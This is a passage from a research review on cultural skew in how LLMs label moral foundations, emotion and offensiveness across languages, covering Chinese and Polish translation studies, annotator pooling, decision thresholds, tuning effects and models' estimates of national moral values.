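| Purity | 69.5% | 7.9% | 55.4% |

Differences in the prompts may explain a little of this, but the main reason is that the papers define a true case differently. The July paper counted a case as true if at least one annotator marked it, so Claude was scored as missing a case even when only one annotator had marked it.

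In August, Skórski and Landowska treated the true label as unknown and estimated it from all the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. To see how this works, suppose that one comment in ten is truly about purity, and that each annotator catches half of these and wrongly marks 4% of the rest. (The paper's own estimates for purity are close to this.) Three annotators read a comment, and one of them marks purity. Multiplying the probabilities gives a weight for each possibility:

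Purity: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

Not purity: 0.9 × 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.0332

The probability of purity is 0.0125 ÷ (0.0125 + 0.0332), or about 27%. The July rule would label this comment purity, but the August method would treat the lone mark as a probable mistake.

The August method has its own weakness, because Skórski and Landowska added the model being tested to the pool of annotators. Suppose the model catches 90% of true cases and wrongly marks 10% of the rest. If it marks the comment above, the probability of purity rises to 77%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 4%. Either way, the estimated label matches the model's. The method is only partly circular, because it also estimates the model's reliability from how well its labels fit the other annotators'. But the Reddit comments have only three or four human labels each, so the model's own label can easily decide a close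 case in its favour.

Skórski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly agreed with the models. Some of the published examples seem generous to the models. For instance, Claude marked the authority foundation in a comment that told someone to report a stolen cat to the police.

Together, the papers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 catches most of the moral content that several annotators agree on, but misses much of what only one of them sees. That may be good enough for studying a community's shared concerns, but not for finding a minority's. The August method makes a minority's concerns harder to see because it assumes that every comment has one true label. An annotator who finds purity in more comments than the others do, perhaps because of a religious upbringing, therefore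 appears to make many mistakes.

The July paper also compared Claude with DeBERTa, a small model fine-tuned on Reddit comments. DeBERTa scored higher on every foundation, with an F1 of 0.71 against Claude's 0.61 for care and 0.44 against 0.33 for purity. A version fine-tuned on tweets instead tied with Claude on care and loyalty and was ahead on the other three. Better instructions reduced the share of purity cases that Claude missed from 69.5% to 60.5%, but they also nearly doubled the rate of false alarms, so the F1 barely changed.

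Newer models are not necessarily better at this. The August paper also tested GPT-5 mini, a small model, on a collection of news articles. It ranked near the middle of the human annotators on loyalty, authority and purity. Neither paper covers the leading models of 2026 or any language other than English.

### Separate foundations inside the models

Other researchers have looked inside models to see whether they represent the foundations separately. They look for a "direction" in the numbers that a model uses to represent a text. A direction is a weighted combination of those numbers that is higher when, for example, the text is about care.

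In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found a distinct direction for each of the five foundations in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The directions already existed after the first stage of training, in which models only learn to predict text, although later training strengthened some and weakened others. When the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers along the direction for a foundation, its answers to the new moral questionnaire shifted towards that foundation in 68 of 70 cases.

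The foundations partly overlap, however. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared directions for six foundations (the usual five and liberty) in three small OLMo models. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.26 between moral foundations but only 0.013 between non-moral concepts, so the foundations evidently share a moral component. The theory also groups care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, separately from loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups. The paper found no sign of this grouping, but its test had too few possible groupings to compare to give a statistically significant result.

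Both studies used English texts. A model that separates care from authority in English has learned the distinction as English writers make it, and may still mislabel a Chinese sentence.

### Four ways to find moral foundations in Chinese

Cheng and Hale made the most direct comparison of methods outside English. They used three sets of Chinese texts:

- 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing, which psychologists had written in English and Chinese speakers translated by hand
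- 1,453 scenarios that 202 Chinese people wrote to illustrate the foundations
- sentences from Chinese news sites, with one-fifth of a collection of about 7,000 held back for testing

The news sentences are closest to real use. They already had labels from a Chinese scheme of "core socialist values" such as patriotism, friendship and the rule of law. Five Chinese speakers with postgraduate degrees matched the scheme's categories to the five moral foundations by majority vote.

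The first method was to translate the Chinese texts with Google Translate and run English tools on them. Mformer, a fine-tuned model, was the best of these tools on the news sentences. The second was the Chinese word list from *C-MFD 2.0*, which Cheng helped create. The third was XLM-T, a small multilingual model fine-tuned on labelled English posts and news texts. The fourth was Llama 3.1, an LLM from 2024. It was tested first with a few examples in the prompt, then after fine-tuning on the English texts and their Chinese translations. The table shows the F1 for each foundation on the news sentences, with Llama's instructions in English.

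| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Sentences given a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Translation and Mformer | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 100% |
| Chinese word list | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 64% |
| XLM-T, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.10 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a few examples | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 80% |
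| Llama 3.1 70B, a few examples | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 72% |

Every method detected care fairly well but had trouble with authority and purity. Translation followed by Mformer did slightly worse than random guessing on loyalty. Without any labels on original Chinese texts, the fine-tuned Llama had the best score for every foundation, with a weighted average F1 of 0.74.

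That 0.74 overstates the model's performance, because it covers only the 72% of sentences that Llama labelled. The scores must exclude unlabelled texts, since the same model had an accuracy of 0.87 on the translated descriptions while labelling only 60% of them. Every text in these tests expresses a foundation, so leaving one unlabelled is a miss. Counting these misses lowers the fine-tuned Llama's accuracy on the news sentences from 0.75 to 0.54, only just above the 0.50 for translation with Mformer. On the scenarios that Chinese people wrote, it falls from 0.82 to 0.45, well below Mformer's 0.69.

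The best method therefore depends on the purpose. The fine-tuned Llama suits a researcher who wants reliable examples of each foundation. It is less suitable for counting how often a community mentions loyalty, because the texts it misses may not be a random sample.

Cheng and Hale rank XLM-T above translation, with an average F1 of 0.63 on the news sentences. But that average includes correct predictions that a foundation is absent, which are easy to make when each sentence has only one foundation. XLM-T's average F1 for detecting the foundations that are present was just 0.31. The word list did much better on the Chinese scenarios, with a weighted average F1 of 0.73, but those scenarios were also part of the work that validated the list.

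Small numbers of local labels helped surprisingly little. XLM-T needed about 1,600 labelled Chinese sentences to reach an average score of 0.70 and about 4,900 to reach 0.80. When the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama on batches of 50 Chinese sentences, its scores first dropped, and those for care, fairness and purity had not properly recovered after 1,000 sentences.

The language of the instructions also affected the results, though not always in the same direction. With a few examples, the smaller Llama had a weighted F1 of 0.53 with English instructions and 0.42 with Chinese ones. The larger one scored 0.51 with English instructions and 0.60 with Chinese ones, but it labelled only 63% of the sentences when the instructions were in Chinese, compared with 86% when they were in English.

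### What translation and Llama missed

Cheng and Hale read 100 mislabelled texts about authority, loyalty and purity to find out what kind of mistakes the methods made. Some meanings had disappeared in translation. A Chinese idiom for faking an accident to claim compensation was translated literally, so the English text no longer described a fraud. Another phrase was translated as "look towards", which didn't suggest that someone was favouring one side. Political euphemisms also lost their meaning, including one that a Chinese reader would recognise as referring to civil servants.

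The fine-tuned Llama, which read the Chinese directly, coped better with slang and idioms. Its errors were subtler:

- Chinese annotators tended to label texts about filial piety, the duty to respect and look after one's elders, as authority. Llama often labelled them only as care.
- The annotators tended to label texts about government and officials as loyalty, where Llama chose authority or fairness.
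- The annotators often associated corrupt politicians and model civil servants with purity, which Llama rarely did.

An American who reads the sentence "He has not visited his sick mother all year" may well see a lonely woman who needs looking after. A Chinese reader can see that too, but may think first of a son who has failed in his duty to a parent. Llama's choice of the first reading is plausible, and would probably match the labels of American students. In a study of Chinese families, however, it would record a concern about duty as one about kindness, and make the writers look more like Americans than they are.

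These patterns are plausible, but we can't tell how common they are, because the researchers chose to examine mistakes on foundations where they expected cultural differences. Some of the disagreement over officials could also come from how the "core socialist values" were matched to the foundations. If patriotism was matched to loyalty, for instance, a sentence about a dedicated official might have been labelled as loyalty too.

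Fine-tuning on English labels can make the problem worse. When Cheng and Hale repeated their fine-tuning experiment on an Italian dataset, performance on loyalty and purity dropped significantly. On the Chinese news sentences, training on the English texts alone lowered the F1 for purity from 0.06 to 0.00. Adding the Chinese translations raised it to 0.43. These results are for a small model from 2024. A stronger model would presumably have more information about filial piety, but it would still lack information about whether the researcher wanted a Chinese reader's label or an American's.

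### English posts translated into Polish

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English tweets and Reddit comments into Polish, for about $200, and found that little of their moral content was lost. The posts came from the United States and elsewhere, and were already labelled for the five foundations.

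Skórski trained a simple classifier on the English posts and another on the Polish translations, then compared them using AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen post with the label than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off for applying a label.

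| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Purity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses were small, at most 0.019 for any foundation, and were largest for authority on both platforms. Some topics had larger drops. In tweets about the slogan "All Lives Matter", for example, the figure for authority fell from 0.875 to 0.828.

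Some translations had grammatical errors, and one turned a neutral phrase about sleeping with someone into a coarser one. Such a change would matter more for research on offensive language than for research on moral foundations. Claude Sonnet also judged a sample of the translations and found no problems in 94.6% of it, but a model may overrate translations from its own family. The classifier results are better evidence because they don't depend on Claude's ratings of its own translations.

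Skórski attributes the larger loss on authority to a real difference in how Poles express it. The experiment can't support this, because no Polish speakers wrote the posts or labelled them. The loss more likely comes from the translation, or from the classifier handling Polish less well than English.

### Why the Chinese and Polish results differ

Cheng and Hale started with texts written by Chinese people or taken from Chinese news sites, and translated them into English. The translation had to preserve local idioms and allusions, and Chinese speakers provided the correct answers. Skórski started with English posts, translated them into Polish and kept the English labels, so the Polish classifier only had to reproduce annotators' judgements of the originals.

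American annotators might label a post that criticises a priest as a challenge to authority, while most Poles would see an insult to something sacred and label it purity. The Polish translation would keep the label "authority", and a classifier that learned to predict that label would be scored as correct. Skórski acknowledges that keeping the original labels makes such differences impossible to measure, and suggests having native speakers relabel a sample of the Polish posts.

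Translation quality probably also explains part of the difference. Cheng and Hale used Google Translate's basic service, whereas Skórski gave a much newer model detailed instructions to preserve slang, sarcasm and tone. Claude might have translated the idiom about faked accidents correctly. But even with a perfect translation of the sentence about the sick mother, an American reader, or a model trained on American labels, would still have to decide what it was about.

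The studies support each other on the use of translated training texts. Cheng and Hale got their best results on the news sentences by translating labelled English texts into Chinese and training Llama on them, an approach much like Skórski's. Adding the translations to the English training texts raised the weighted F1 from 0.65 to 0.74. A Polish researcher with no labelled data could reasonably use the translated posts to look for expressions of care. For authority and purity, the Chinese results are a reason to have Polish readers check a sample first.

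### Posts that native speakers labelled

A corpus of posts written and labelled by local people avoids both translation and foreign annotators. The largest one described here is Cao and colleagues' corpus of 25,671 posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, 55% of them labelled non-moral. Of the three models they tested, GPT-4 did best with an overall F1 of 0.60, followed by Llama 3 with 0.56 and Qwen 2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.38. Qwen 2 was usually right when it assigned a label, with a precision of 0.75, but its recall was 0.32. All three models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a Chinese model will be better at labelling Chinese morality.

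The labels may partly reflect the local habits that Cheng and Hale noticed. Annotators chose purity for 16% of the posts about a meeting between the Chinese and American leaders, compared with 5% of posts overall. They may have linked purity to politicians' conduct, as the annotators of the news sentences did, though the posts could have involved purity for other reasons.

The categories still came from abroad. The three students who labelled the posts followed a guide based on the standard five moral foundations, each divided into a virtue and a vice, and kept only the most important label for each post. A post about filial piety could therefore be labelled as care or authority, but not both, and there was no label for filial piety itself.

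The platform also shapes the corpus. Cao and colleagues note that Weibo's strict moderation leads people to write indirectly and avoid anything that might be censored. A model trained on these posts would learn how people write about right and wrong when they know a censor may be reading. It might do less well on their private messages or on posts by Chinese speakers in Singapore.

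## What counts as culturally skewed processing, and where it enters

A model's processing is culturally skewed when it systematically serves some communities' meanings and norms worse than others'. Two results look like examples of this, but the faults are different. Qwen2.5-72B scored half as well on emotions in Emakhuwa as in Portuguese, and more training on Emakhuwa would probably help, whereas Llama 3.1 often labelled Chinese texts about duty to one's parents as texts about care, a sensible reading that an American might share.

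### Four kinds of skew

The term covers at least four faults:

- Accuracy gap: the model makes more errors on one community's texts than on another's.
- Directional skew: the errors lean one way, as when a model over-flags a community's harmless posts.
- Imposed standard: the model judges one community's texts by another community's norm.
- Flattening: the model's labels make communities look more alike than they are.

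A researcher can find an accuracy gap or a directional skew by collecting each community's labels for its own texts, then counting the model's errors and sorting them by type. An imposed standard is harder to find, because the researcher needs two communities' labels for the same texts to see whose the model matches. To find flattening, the researcher has to compare how much people's labels differ between communities with how much the model's labels do.

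Flattening can occur even if a model has the same error rates for every community. Suppose that 30% of one community's posts and 10% of another's are about purity. In both communities, the model correctly labels 60% of the purity posts and wrongly labels 10% of the other posts as being about purity. It will then apply the purity label to 25% of the first community's posts and 15% of the second's, so a real difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 10.

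Flattening can also get worse while a model becomes more accurate. In *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Zhang fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as particular people, such as a Chinese woman who teaches. They scored how far apart the answers of simulated people from different countries were, from 0 (identical) to 100 (opposite). Real respondents averaged 37.9. The models averaged between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and between 0.5 and 10.6 afterwards, even though their answers now matched real respondents' answers better. The fine-tuned models had largely learned to give the most common answer, regardless of whom they were simulating.

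The 37.9 figure overstates the cultural difference, because two people from the same country would also disagree on many questions. But a model that scores 0.5 gives almost everyone the same opinions.

### How equal accuracy can hide skew

Suppose two communities each post 10,000 texts, 500 of them offensive. A model makes 1,000 errors on each community's texts, but of different kinds.

| | First community | Second community |
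|---|---|---|
| Offensive texts found | 200 | 450 |
| Offensive texts missed | 300 | 50 |
| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 700 | 950 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Share of all texts flagged | 9% | 14% |

In the first community, most of the offensive texts stay up. In the second, the model catches nearly all of them but wrongly flags 250 more harmless texts than in the first. F1 is higher for the second community, which suggests that the model serves it better, though perhaps not the people whose harmless texts were flagged. A researcher who only counted flags would conclude that offensive texts were about one and a half times as common in the second community as in the first, when the true rate is 5% in both.

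A model can also be equally accurate in two languages but make errors on different texts in each. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 60% in both languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. Such a model would be right in both languages on only 20% of the questions.

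### How pooled labels can overrule a community

Counting errors works only if the reference labels are right for the community in question. Suppose that 70% of people in group A and 30% of people in group B find a text offensive, and that 80% of the annotators come from A. The share of annotators who find the text offensive is then:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The majority label is "offensive", although 70% of group B disagrees. No annotator has made a mistake. With these numbers, whichever group supplies more than half of the annotators determines the label.

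Real panels are small, so chance also affects the label. Five annotators drawn at random from this pool would label the text offensive about 72% of the time, and five drawn from B would do so about 16% of the time.

A model that perfectly reproduced the pooled majority labels would make no errors on a test that used the same labels, but it would apply group A's standard to group B on every text like this one. A researcher could detect this only by recording each annotator's group and scoring the model against each group's labels separately.

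### Should a text and its faithful translation get the same label?

A model that labels a Hindi post differently from its English translation must be wrong about at least one of them if a text and its translation should always get the same label. If they sometimes shouldn't, the different labels may reflect a real difference between Indian and American readers.

One argument for consistency is fairness. Two people who post the same thing on the same platform can reasonably expect the same treatment, and nobody should be able to escape a flag by switching languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* argues that a model should keep its stance on a cultural topic when the same user changes only the language of the conversation.

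Differences between languages may also be failures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental health, and rated depression as less severe, in Chinese than in English. These differences seem unlikely to help a Chinese speaker with depression.

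One argument for local norms is that a single label for every language reflects the norms of the place it came from. Many medical benchmarks translate questions from one language and keep the original answers, which may be wrong elsewhere. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a chatbot for Indian women that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law. Consistency across languages does not prevent this problem, since a model can consistently give a Mexican user the typical American answer.

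The translated memes labelled in five countries provide more direct evidence. Two native speakers of each language had checked the translations, yet all five countries agreed on the label for only 44% of the memes. Any single label for the rest would overrule the majority in at least one country. Some of these splits would occur by chance, but seven people with ties to both India and the United States also explained the disagreements between those two countries. About 85% of their explanations concerned probable cultural differences, such as social norms, history or a stereotype that exists in only one of the countries. Only 5.2% concerned language errors.

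Experts disagree about which approach is better, at least in medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach serves patients better.

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) suggests that consistency across languages is desirable where people can check an answer independently, but may be a distortion where judgements rest on social norms. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes general facts from culturally grounded questions.

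This distinction doesn't settle how to label emotion, because what the writer felt is a fact, but researchers usually have only readers' guesses about it. It is more useful to ask whom the label describes and whether the translation has changed who that is. The language of a text isn't enough to tell, because a Spanish medical question, for instance, may come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca.

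The case for keeping labels consistent across languages is stronger for emotion. Translating a grieving man's post into English does not change his grief, so the label should stay the same. It should come from readers who understand how his community expresses grief. The same applies to moral concerns if the researcher wants to know what the writer cares about. A Chinese sentence about neglecting a sick mother is still about filial duty in translation.

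The case for local norms is stronger for offensiveness, because the label describes how an audience reacts, and a translated text usually has a different audience. Hate speech falls somewhere in between. An attack on a religious group is an attack in any language, so expecting the same label across languages is the better starting point, but readers elsewhere may miss the allusion that makes the text an attack.

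When researchers compare communities, they need to apply the same definition to all of them. If they use each community's own definition of "offensive", they can't tell whether one community writes ruder posts or takes offence more easily.

### Training text

Skew can enter through a model's training text, because some languages and cultures supply far more of it than others. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites used English in August 2026, while 6.0% used Spanish, the next most common language. Common Crawl, which collects web pages in bulk and makes them freely available, acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English content".

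A model's own training mixture can be even more uneven. *MrBERT* (2026) gives a full breakdown for a small multilingual model, whose training data was 67% English, 9% Spanish and 0.01% Irish. *TokEval* (2026) used a mixture with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil, measured in bytes, and describes differences this large as typical of real datasets.

Few developers disclose in detail which languages their training data contains. In *What Carries Forward?* (2026), Islam and Zaman audited the documentation of 41 releases of models with publicly available weights. Only two releases gave enough detail about languages to meet the audit's standard. Llama 2 had met it, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. Researchers who attribute a model's skew to its training text therefore usually have to guess what that text contained.

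OLMo-7B is an exception because its training data is public. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what the model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures to that data. The model gave more memorised answers for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare cultures. It also tended to name extremely common foods and clothes whichever culture it was asked about.

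More text in a language does not always help. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, tested models on 58,086 names and other items associated with Arab or Western culture. The gap in performance between the two cultures was larger in Arabic than in English. The models struggled in Arabic with some very common items because the words had other meanings, as with the name Karim, which also means "generous". Naous and Xu trace the problem partly to tokenisation, the way models split text into pieces according to how often the pieces occur. A larger Arabic vocabulary made the problem worse.

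This research links skew to training text but doesn't show how the text affects labels for emotion, offence or morals. To show that, someone would have to train otherwise identical LLMs on different mixtures of text and compare their labels. The effect of the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning is better established. In the hate speech experiment, for instance, pooling every language's training data lowered the scores for Persian and Malay.

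### Label schemes and annotators

The list of possible labels can impose a standard before annotation starts. Kučera and Mehl describe an "imposed-etic" approach, in which researchers apply one culture's categories to another. The Portuguese word *saudade*, roughly a longing for something absent, would have no label in a scheme based on English emotion words.

Emotion labels can also differ in meaning between languages. Kučera and Mehl cite a study of emotion words in nearly 2,500 languages, which found that some Austronesian languages use the same word for "pity" and "love". In Tai-Kadai languages, the family that includes Thai, "fear" was more closely associated with grief and regret than elsewhere. An annotator who marks a Thai post as fearful may therefore mean something slightly different from an English annotator using the same label.

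Annotators cannot record honour if their labelling scheme leaves it out, but no one has measured how much skew such gaps cause in practice. To find out, researchers would need to label the same texts under both a local scheme and an imported one.

Direct evidence shows that the choice of annotators matters. Lee and colleagues kept the English posts the same and changed only the annotators, and those from distant countries agreed less often than random mixed groups did. The meme study is a less clean test because the language changed along with the annotators. Even so, agreement between the United States and India was about six standard deviations below that of random groups, too large a gap to be due to chance, and language errors accounted for few of the disagreements.

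### Translation and the language of the prompt

Translation can lose meaning, as it did with the Chinese idiom for faking an accident. It can also carry the original annotators' judgements into another language, as in the Polish experiment.

The effect of prompt language is easy to test, because a researcher can change the language and nothing else. Vicario and colleagues took 13 questions from international values surveys about whether actions such as divorce, tax cheating and political violence could be justified. They put these questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in the languages each country's survey had used.

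The answers varied considerably with the prompt language, but they did not reliably move towards the views of the people who speak it. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD and other countries shrank, mainly because answers about divorce, abortion and similar topics clustered around WEIRD values, but differences between countries grew on political violence.

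The paper is unclear about the direction of the skew on personal topics. It describes the model as both more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries and close to the values of WEIRD countries, which it calls more accepting. The evidence for flattening is therefore stronger than the evidence for a skew in a particular direction.

A prompt in the local language does not bring local norms with it, possibly because models store language and culture partly in different places. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons, or small processing units, that responded most selectively to text from each of six cultures. On average, 56.7% of the neurons they found for a culture were not specific to its language. In principle, a prompt in Persian could activate what a model has learned about Persian grammar without activating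 much of what it has learned about Iranian norms.

This explanation is still tentative because some of the "culture" neurons may simply respond to the style of the text. The researchers identified the language neurons using Wikipedia, and the culture neurons using a mixture that included proverbs, poetry and survey statements. The practical evidence for emotion labelling is still that English instructions usually worked better in *BRIGHTER*.

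### Tuning on human preferences

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then train it to produce the kind of answer that people, or another model, rate higher than the alternatives, which is called preference tuning. The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning often affects cultural skew more than preference tuning does. Preference tuning may also contribute, because a small group's tastes can shape a model used all over the world.

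In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared public versions of Llama 2 and Mistral before and after each stage of tuning. The models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to guess the secret word. Before tuning, accuracy was about equally low for all three dialects, at roughly 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. In one case, supervised fine-tuning improved Mistral's accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian English and 20 for Indian English, which opened a wide gap between the dialects. Preference tuning then changed the results much less.

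Tuning also increased the models' agreement with Americans on opinion surveys, relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Before tuning, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards the reverse was true. Ryan and colleagues note that they compared released models and could not test individual changes to the training.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the training themselves, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' stances on topics such as immigration, often very early in training. A small Llama trained on real conversations with a chatbot became much more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, while the same model trained on a synthetic set of tasks became more likely to give answers supporting immigration.

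Preference tuning on standard data changed the models' stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. The stances did change when Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers with clearly different values. Preference tuning can therefore cause skew, but ordinary preference data may not contain enough contrast to do so.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found a similar lack of variety in models' answers. In a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred. Yet ordinary sets of model responses covered traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and "survival" values, which put security first, 30% of the time. People who prefer those values would often have no answer to choose that reflects them.

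The experiment closest to the pooled-label example is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), by Liu, Xu and colleagues. They trained models on survey questions to which the majorities of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and varied the share of answers that came from each group from 0% to 100%. On questions covered by the training, every training method exaggerated the imbalance. If 60% of the answers came from Democrats, for example, the trained model would typically give the Democrats' answer more than 60% of the time.

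The exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still favoured the larger group. It was also weaker when training ended with GRPO, a method that rewards a model for its better answers. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture could remove an existing preference. With DPO, a common form of preference tuning, a strong preference disappeared only when the new data clearly favoured the other group. Smaller models trained on a model's outputs also picked up its preferences, even when those outputs contained no opinion questions.

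These experiments show that the mix of opinions in training data affects the opinions a model expresses. They did not test whether it also affects how the model labels other people's posts. A model trained mostly on one group's opinions would plausibly also read a joke or an insult as that group does, but this is an inference. The word-guessing game is closer to labelling, because the models had to interpret what other people had said.

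### The decision threshold

Many classifiers give each text a score, and the developer chooses the score above which a text counts as offensive. Lowering this threshold catches more offensive texts but also flags more harmless ones. The two communities with 1,000 errors each might therefore differ only in how high the model scores their texts. If the second community's texts all received slightly higher scores, perhaps because its members swear more in ordinary conversation, a shared threshold could produce a pattern like the one in the table.

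A shared threshold can also impose one community's tolerance on another. American annotators labelled 51% of the memes as hate speech, and Chinese annotators labelled 63%. Even if a model ranked the 300 memes by hatefulness exactly as both groups would, a threshold set to flag the top 51% would match the American labels perfectly but miss 36 memes that most Chinese annotators considered hateful.

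An LLM that answers only "yes" or "no" has no visible threshold, but the wording of the question can affect its answers in a similar way. This happened when GPT-5.2 was used to detect hostility to immigrants in German comments.

It follows arithmetically that a shared threshold can cause skew, but how much it actually causes is largely unmeasured. The closest evidence is the study of reclaimed slurs by HB and colleagues, in which the best threshold differed between English, Spanish and Italian. However, the tweets and annotators may also have differed between the languages.

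## Whether models judge by one society's morals

In much of the research on LLMs, culture and morality, researchers ask a model what Moroccans value, or whether a son was wrong to lie to his father, and compare its answers with people's. They don't ask it to label texts. The models often do badly outside the West, but researchers have barely tested whether a model that is wrong about what Moroccans value also mislabels what they write.

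### Detecting, estimating and judging

Given the invented post about the daughter who left home, a model is detecting when it identifies which moral concerns the post raises. It is estimating when it predicts how much people in the family's country care about a father's authority, and judging when it labels the daughter's conduct right or wrong.

A person can be good at recognising moral appeals in a text, estimating a society's moral opinions or judging as its members do, and bad at the other two. An atheist historian can recognise every appeal to purity in a medieval sermon without agreeing with any of them. A pollster may know what share of Egyptians disapprove of divorce but be unable to read Arabic. Someone who has never left her village may judge as her neighbours do but guess badly at the moral views of people elsewhere in the country.

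Poor estimates of a population's values and verdicts that seem foreign to it are therefore evidence about detection only if a model that misjudges those values, or applies another society's standards, also mislabels what members of that population write.

### Estimates for 48 countries

The largest test of how well models estimate people's moral views is in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026). According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers compared models' estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who had rated statements about the six moral foundations from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times, and ran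 similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in the West. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones, whereas a stereotype of a traditional society would exaggerate its concern for purity.

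The researchers calculated each country's total error by squaring the error on each of the six foundations, adding the squares and taking the square root. An error of half a point on every foundation, for example, gives √(6 × 0.25), or about 1.22. The errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. This measure ignores direction, so the total error can be the same whether the models overestimate a country's values or underestimate them.

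The researchers also checked whether the language of the questions caused the underestimates. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the questions in the same languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. The pattern also appeared in 63-country data based on a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven forms of cooperation, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave.

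The main survey was online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than their compatriots. This could make the models look more accurate than they are. If Moroccans who answer online surveys care less about purity than other Moroccans do, the models' real error on purity is larger than the measured error.

Differences in how people use rating scales are harder to rule out. People in some countries may agree more readily with any survey statement. They would then seem more concerned about every foundation, and a model that didn't account for this habit would underestimate their ratings for all of them. The translated survey and the second theory don't remove this problem if both also rely on people rating statements. The models would still be wrong about how Nigerians answer questionnaires, but not necessarily about what Nigerians value.

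The questionnaire may also work less well in some places. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* describes a study of the six-foundation version in 19 countries, fewer than half the number in this comparison.

The GPT models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026.

### A correlation of 0.90 with world surveys

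In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) got a more favourable result from 20 models, the newest from early 2025. They told each model to recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce or bribery, reason step by step about whether people there would find it acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. They compared these scores with national averages from the World Values Survey, which covered 19 topics in 55 countries.

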